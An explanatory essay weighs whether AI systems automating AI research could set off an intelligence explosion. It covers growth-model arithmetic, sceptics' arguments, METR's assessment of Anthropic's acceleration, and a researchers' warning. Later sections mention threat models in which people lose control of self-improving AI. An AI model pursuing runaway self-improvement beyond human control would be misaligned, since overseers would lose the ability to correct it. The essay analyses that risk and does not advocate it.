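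Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued more broadly in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that as scientists study a natural system such as the brain more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They expected this "complexity brake" to slow both neuroscience and the writing of intelligent software, however fast computers became. Kurzweil replied the same month that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

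The planning example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, at least on a well-defined problem. The genome is weaker evidence, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Neither side said how much more research each further gain would take.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that research productivity in chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling of chip density took 18 times as much research at the end as at the start. They counted research in "effective" researchers, which the OECD explains as research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so money spent on equipment also counts as researchers. Thorstad cites a steeper decline in medicine. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs in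 the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

### The feedback condition

Harder research doesn't rule out an explosion if the researchers are also getting better. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how Philippe Aghion and two other economists used a single parameter to express which effect is stronger.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a given computer can do with it, and let R be the research effort. Suppose that:

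growth rate of S = k × Rᵃ × S⁻ᵇ

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, but if a is lower, some of the extra work is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If b = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate a fixed team can achieve.

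While people do the research, R depends on hiring. For S to grow at a steady rate, Rᵃ must rise as fast as Sᵇ, so each doubling of research effort brings a/b doublings of software. That ratio is r, the return to research, which economists can estimate from past data.

If AI does the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much of it, R rises in proportion to S and the growth rate becomes proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

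| | a = 1, b = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | a = 1, b = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| Total for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |
| Total for all doublings | about 93 months | no limit |

With r at 1.25, the doubling times shrink and add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months using the unrounded ratio, so in theory software becomes infinitely good in less than eight years. With r at 0.8, diminishing returns prevent an explosion because each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient within 25 years. A human team of fixed size, facing the same b of 1.25 and starting at the same speed, would need about 4,200 years to achieve the same gain.

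No real process reaches the infinity in the first column. After 43 doublings, each further doubling would have to take less than a day, and software would be almost nine trillion times as efficient as at the start. A training run that used to take three months would finish in under a millionth of a second. Long before that, programs would reach the minimum amount of computation their tasks require. The exponents would change too, because a and b describe the ideas available now, and those ideas may run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a low-level program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as fast. They expect some "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

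The chip figures give an r of about 5 in this equation, because density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. If chips had been doing the research themselves, and twice the density had meant twice the research, the loop would have been far stronger than an explosion requires. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion if the technology improves enough over the same period. AI software may have a much lower r than chips did, and a loop that runs through chips would also have to wait for factories.

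### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts only that a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence would follow, ending with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that defenders of this view have given too little evidence for anyone to be confident in it, not that such growth is physically impossible.

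He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. The economist Robin Hanson offers some support in *Value Explosions Are Rare*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson says that self-reinforcing gains happen, as when a new feature brings customers whose money pays for the next feature, but that they soon slow down. He makes an exception for the world as a whole, where many small improvements have long made further improvements easier. It is unclear whether AI research is more like one company's product or the world economy, so the right starting probability for such growth is also unclear.

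Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, whoever works on them. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and a better fisherman faces the same pond. This is an argument that b is above zero, which most proponents accept. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that standard models of economic growth assume strong diminishing returns and still predict explosive growth if AI can replace most workers and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Someone objects in reply that the paper is about machine intelligence, not the economy. But the mathematics is the same, so Thorstad needs evidence that r is low.

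His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Another commenter under Harris's summary objects that bottlenecks did not stop programs from surpassing people at chess and Go. But games don't require long experiments, so they are weak evidence about research that does require them. A better reply in the same thread is that researchers can often work around a shortage. If data is scarce, they can look for methods that need less of it, or use computers to generate more.

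Thorstad also expects physical constraints to slow growth, just as energy, capital and the size of atoms have slowed improvements in chips. Like Walsh's limits, these constraints must eventually take effect, but nobody knows how far today's software is from reaching them.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. He adds that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. The ratings are a poor example, because 400 extra points multiply a chess player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. This is Walsh's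 problem of choosing a scale again. Thorstad's argument does show that a thousandfold gain in software efficiency need not produce anything a thousand times as intelligent, so an accelerating loop could still end with a machine much less impressive than the one Chalmers describes.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers uses the example of Alan Turing to support his assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. He says Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was fairly small, but it was enough for him to design a computer when an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will last. He also notes that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers,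 so intelligence and design ability are different. Both points seem right. Chalmers can base his argument on design ability alone, but he then has no evidence that gains in it stay proportionate over many generations of machines.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the speed at which an AI improves equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. He considers it highly likely that the takeoff will be either "fast", taking minutes, hours or days, or "moderate", taking months or years. In his illustrative model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

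In the notation used here, that model sets b to zero, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Bostrom justified it by supposing that AI systems' capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort behind chips had risen eighteenfold, and that intelligence had not kept pace with hardware.

Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of each unit of improvement, has been rising, but this goes too far for chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors. The effort needed to add each transistor had therefore fallen enormously, though not as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's case thus depends on his claim that intelligence lags behind hardware.

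Thorstad is more persuasive about Bostrom's other scenarios. For example, Bostrom suggested that an AI might improve rapidly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Companies have since trained language models on a large share of the text on the internet, and the models became far more capable, but over several years and at great expense. Bostrom also suggested that AI might be missing only a single clever insight. That is possible, but as Thorstad says, it restates the hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

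An r above 1 does not imply a takeoff in days, because the speed of a takeoff depends as much on how fast research is going when AI takes it over as on r. In the accelerating case in the table, where the first doubling takes twelve months, the first thousandfold gain takes almost six years. If the first doubling took one month, the same gain would take almost six months.

### What the estimates of r show

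Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, made the best-known case that r could be high enough. In its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude from historical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research. Their estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models have very wide ranges that include values above and below 1, so they allow for an explosion but don't show that one would happen.

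Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, and their calculation shows why the figure is so uncertain. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, they use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. They assume research effort also triples each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are therefore equal, and their ratio is exactly 1.

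But other published estimates of software progress range from 2.5-fold a year (for the largest models, counting only the main stage of training) to tenfold. If research effort still triples, r is about 0.8 on the lower estimate, so the loop dies down, and 2.1 on the higher, so it accelerates strongly. Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they infer it by taking the improvement in AI and subtracting what they think extra computing power explains. For models since 2024, they often have to guess even the amount of computing power.

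Past figures for r may also not apply when AI does the research, because they come from human teams that grew over several years, whereas a company could suddenly start a million AI researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but add very little on the hardest ones. If so, the value of a would be lower for AI agents than it was for human laboratories, which would also lower r.

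Fast progress alone isn't enough to determine the value of r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that more productive research can speed up AI progress without making the feedback strong enough to sustain itself. The feedback can also become self-sustaining while progress still looks ordinary. In the same model, companies that share their improvements can sustain an acceleration together even if none of them could do it alone.

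### Would scarce computing power cap the loop?

In the equation, doubling the efficiency of software allows twice as much research. But AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and these use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its products.

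Suppose we change the worked example so that research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and doubling only the thinking raises effort by a factor of √2. If AI multiplies the thinking while the number of experiments stays fixed, the growth rate in the accelerating case becomes proportional to S to the power 0.5 − 0.8. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the last, and r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, a fixed number of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

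Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computers can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the balance between the two changed with their relative cost. In their basic model, researchers can largely make up for scarce computers, but in a second model, which allows for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, they cannot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

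The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. If they have to test each idea at the scale of the latest models, the supply of computers still limits progress. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives the sceptics some support. It found that software progress had been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some of the gains came only because companies kept buying more computers. If those purchases stopped, software progress might slow. Cunningham and colleagues mention another explanation, that researchers looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them.

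In practice, companies won't keep the number of computers fixed, because better AI brings in money that buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this economic loop can combine with the research loop to offset diminishing returns, so growth could become explosive even if neither loop were enough alone. But chips need factories and power stations, so the combined loop would run much more slowly than one in software.

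### The 2026 calculations

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because people use it for everything from mild assistance to full automation. To answer their question, they multiply r by the effect of software efficiency on AI capabilities and by the effect of capabilities on research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

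They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to that score. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that doubling also doubles research effort, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%.

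Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

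The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own reports. It also covers only the engineers' work, which is just part of research. Both problems suggest the loop is weaker than 9% implies. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI went from being of doubtful help to helping a great deal, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

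The result also depends heavily on r. If software efficiency is improving tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the same 9% would sustain the loop. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 19%. The comparison between 15% and 9% is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet sustaining itself. Naam finds a larger gap. He estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

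Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out but find overwhelming evidence for none of them, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the near term, they think AI is more likely to become very good at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as mathematics and making code run faster, and to improve more slowly elsewhere.

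An acceleration of that kind could also end quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. The robot may fill many baskets in its first hour and then leave the high branches to people. Measuring only that first hour would make AI research look far more automated than it is. But the robot might also get taller, since each new model can find improvements that the last one missed.

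The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also published an estimate in 2026. According to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more research money than the last. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

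Rising costs show that b is above zero, but so did the eighteenfold rise for chips, and r was still about 5 there. The question is whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. The answer depends partly on figures only the companies have, such as how much of their research budget now goes to running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but did not say how large the share had become.

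## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on public test scores and engineers' impressions of how much AI helps them. METR has since examined the company from the inside, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

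### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied test scores for unreleased models, records of hiring and computing power, the amount of code people produced, and spending on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what they can do.

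METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test works for long, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100% on an easy test. The index instead combines scores from many tests. It estimates every test's difficulty and every model's ability together, using the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can therefore be compared on one scale, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

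METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with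 Claude Mythos (spring 2026) and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The later internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible.

### Why METR credits AI

Models usually improve when companies train them with more computing power, or "compute". But training compute grows every year, so it could explain an acceleration only if that growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of work and estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and better algorithms. It says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check the full calculation, but a company's records should show fairly clearly whether its training compute started growing faster.

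The other possible causes are harder to separate. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but calls this a judgement with substantial uncertainty. The guess applies to October 2026, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The researchers it interviewed gave different explanations. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff have no consensus on AI's share.

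In informal Slack polls, the company's staff also estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a researcher who works faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

A simple model shows how much the waiting could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

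speed of software progress = k × L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, C is the compute available for research, and k is a constant. If C stays fixed, multiplying labour by 3.5 doubles the speed of progress. METR (2026) reached about the same figure in a July note, where it guessed that overall research would double in speed when researchers became around 3.5 times as productive. If labour had really increased twelvefold, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, well above what METR found. Either staff overestimate their gains or the equation gives labour too much weight.

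Tadepalli uses the equation to challenge the 80% guess. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computers for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, but research compute is a separate quantity. If AI doubles labour and the company also doubles research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would have made it only 46% faster, so AI directly contributes a little less than half of the increase. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

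The objection is reasonable, but if the company bought the extra computers because AI could make use of them, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. The distinction still matters for the intelligence explosion, because a loop that needs more computers at every step runs more slowly than one in software alone.

### How far to trust the figure

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR kept control of its own conclusions,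 but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its team also disagreed, and the twofold estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any, to 2.9 times. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is an example of Walsh's problem of choosing a scale. Recent progress has been faster than it looks if the hardest tests are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, and slower if they are closer together.

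When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later rise was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with their scores misleading. METR also gives reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

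AECI also relies on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. In a second METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some of their other abilities continued to improve exponentially. AI could therefore double the speed of work on well-specified tasks while speeding up the choice of what to research much less.

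METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. But METR does not think AI can yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" in this area, which METR takes to mean that such contributions could come soon. For now, the speed-up comes mainly from people working with AI assistance.

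### The companies' own figures

Most earlier evidence came from AI companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Anthropic conceded that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One possible reason, according to METR's July note, is that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. Another is that people may now ask for minor programs they would never have bothered to write.

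Another of Anthropic's measures is less vulnerable to padding. The company gives new models some training code and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. That is an impressive gain on one kind of task, but nobody outside the company has audited the figures. If AI had sped up all of research as much, METR would have found an acceleration much greater than twofold.

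A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months, which is more revealing than asking how productive they feel. The median answer was 40% of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. By Greenblatt's equation, that makes progress 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute gives 1.2 times. The trades were hypothetical and the survey covered only one company, but the answers suggest much smaller gains than Anthropic's Slack polls do.

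Companies also publish risk reports, and METR has criticised two of Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It said that the staff survey was too small, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

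Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to score near the top of its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

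METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "about 2" may both have been accurate, but they give readers different impressions. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

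### Naam's case that no explosion is in sight

On 27 September, before METR's assessment came out, Ramez Naam published the most detailed sceptical reading of the evidence. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he argues that this feedback is far too weak to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's summary, he says that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that greater capability brings diminishing returns, that faster progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and that no acceleration is visible.

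METR's report bears most directly on the claim about acceleration. Naam relied largely on public data, but METR could see three models that were not public. If METR is right, progress inside one leading company had already sped up when Naam was writing. He may still be right about the public record, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with a much smaller effect across the industry.

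His point about short tasks has held up better. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast improvement, but the agents still failed at most of the longer tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These results are consistent with METR's finding that people remain central to research at Anthropic. AI could still be speeding up research, since an assistant that handles a two-hour job can save a researcher two hours.

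Naam returned to this point in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticised METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. On METR's figures, the horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but more recently it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Naam compares METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

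Naam has a good explanation for the gap. A test that a computer can grade needs a definite right answer, so it leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. METR is trying to deal with the same problem by using more open-ended tasks in its November update. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because he uses little data from that company, which has released fewer details than OpenAI.

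METR only partly answers his argument about cost. It rules out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's point about research compute remains, and agents are expensive too. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices it charges customers, 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges, but the computing power they use can't go to experiments or customers.

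METR saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, data or either kind of compute would stop progress within twelve months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment and Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence. Even if METR is right, returns can diminish for years without stopping progress. METR's findings are therefore compatible with Naam's main conclusion that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though there is now better evidence than in September that some loop exists.

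### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen quickly. In an argument that Noahpinion quotes, he points out that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later it had solved one of the great open problems of mathematics (by OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes result). He argues that wherever computers can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and he expects the same in AI research. AI research also has checkable results, and it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, which current systems are unusually good at.

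Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work each week as a human one. He says today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people and don't stop at night or at weekends. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Multiplying that by the tenfold speed gives 42, which roughly supports his estimate.

The comparison with mathematics works well for some parts of AI research, such as making training code run faster. Anthropic's results on that task rose from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in less than a year, much like the progress in mathematics. The comparison works less well for deciding which questions to ask. AI systems did a small amount of this kind of work when they designed tests for METR's researchers, and none of the tests was useful. Progress in mathematics also needs little besides thinking and computer checks, whereas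 a promising idea in AI may need an expensive experiment. In Greenblatt's equation, 50 times as much labour with the same research compute makes progress about 8.6 times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, but the equation may not hold so far beyond observed conditions.

Patel could reply that AI systems will also learn judgement once companies find ways to train them on it. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist now. These would help only if someone can score judgement quickly enough to train on it, and a poor choice of research direction can take months to become apparent.

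### The researchers' warning

On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a paper through a University of Cambridge programme, warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The signatories, who wrote in a personal capacity, included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argued that an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less, and that governments should prepare now because it may be too late once one has begun (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

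They relied partly on Anthropic's data. AI's share of the code the company approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They say some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. If its AI reached expert level, one developer could then run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

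The 26% figure can be consistent with METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own, because it measures how much of the work AI does, not how important that work is. A company could hand over thousands of routine jobs and still depend on a few dozen people for the most important decisions. Extrapolating from the rise from 1% to 26% to predict a date for full automation is risky for the same reason. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, does this and gets near-full automation by the end of 2027. That could be right, but only if the remaining three quarters of the work are not much harder to automate than the first quarter.

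The authors say an explosion is possible. Their worst case, in which people lose control of AI and may go extinct, would require further steps. They also expect benefits, including medical cures years earlier. Tasks that are hard to automate, a shortage of computers for experiments, or diminishing returns could still prevent the explosion. METR's report weakens the case for an imminent shortage of computers or data at one company, but it cannot show what would happen after full automation, which nobody has tried.

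### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, progress has to keep getting faster. Suppose a company now makes two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, every year. At that pace, it will make six years' worth over the next three years. If its pace instead doubles every year, it will make 4 + 8 + 16, or 28 years' worth. METR's estimate fits both futures, as well as one in which the pace falls back because AI has helped with the easy parts and the rest is harder. Each gain leads to a larger one only if r, the return to research, is high enough.

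There was an earlier speed-up of about the same size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. This was around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed an acceleration and the fourth did not. If progress had been compounding since then, the index should have kept getting steeper, but Naam found no sign of that in 2026. A new method had sped up progress without setting off a runaway process. The 2026 speed-up could turn out the same way, although AI itself seems to have played a much larger part in it.

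A second assessment by METR, using the same method, would help tell these cases apart. Because the uncertainty is so wide, a rise from 1.9 to 2.3 would mean little, but a figure of 4 a year from now would be hard to dismiss. That figure would be stronger evidence of self-improvement if Anthropic's staff and research compute had grown no faster than before, because the extra speed would then have to come from better AI. A similar rise at OpenAI and Google would make it unlikely that Anthropic was merely catching up.

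Revenue is a less reliable guide. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, came to make up more of the total.

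Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, and has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Companies could report this figure regularly without revealing how they train their models. It would show whether prediction was improving faster, but not whether AI had become any better at choosing which experiment to run.

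## If there is no singularity, does the danger go away?

AI could still cause a catastrophe even if the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fades and AI never improves itself at a runaway pace. Terrorists could use it to design a pathogen, or governments could hand vital systems to software that they only partly understand. Sceptics often dismiss an intelligence explosion and the danger from AI together. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion and, in the same sentence, about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Doubt about loss of control needs a separate argument, because people can lose control of a system that isn't improving itself.

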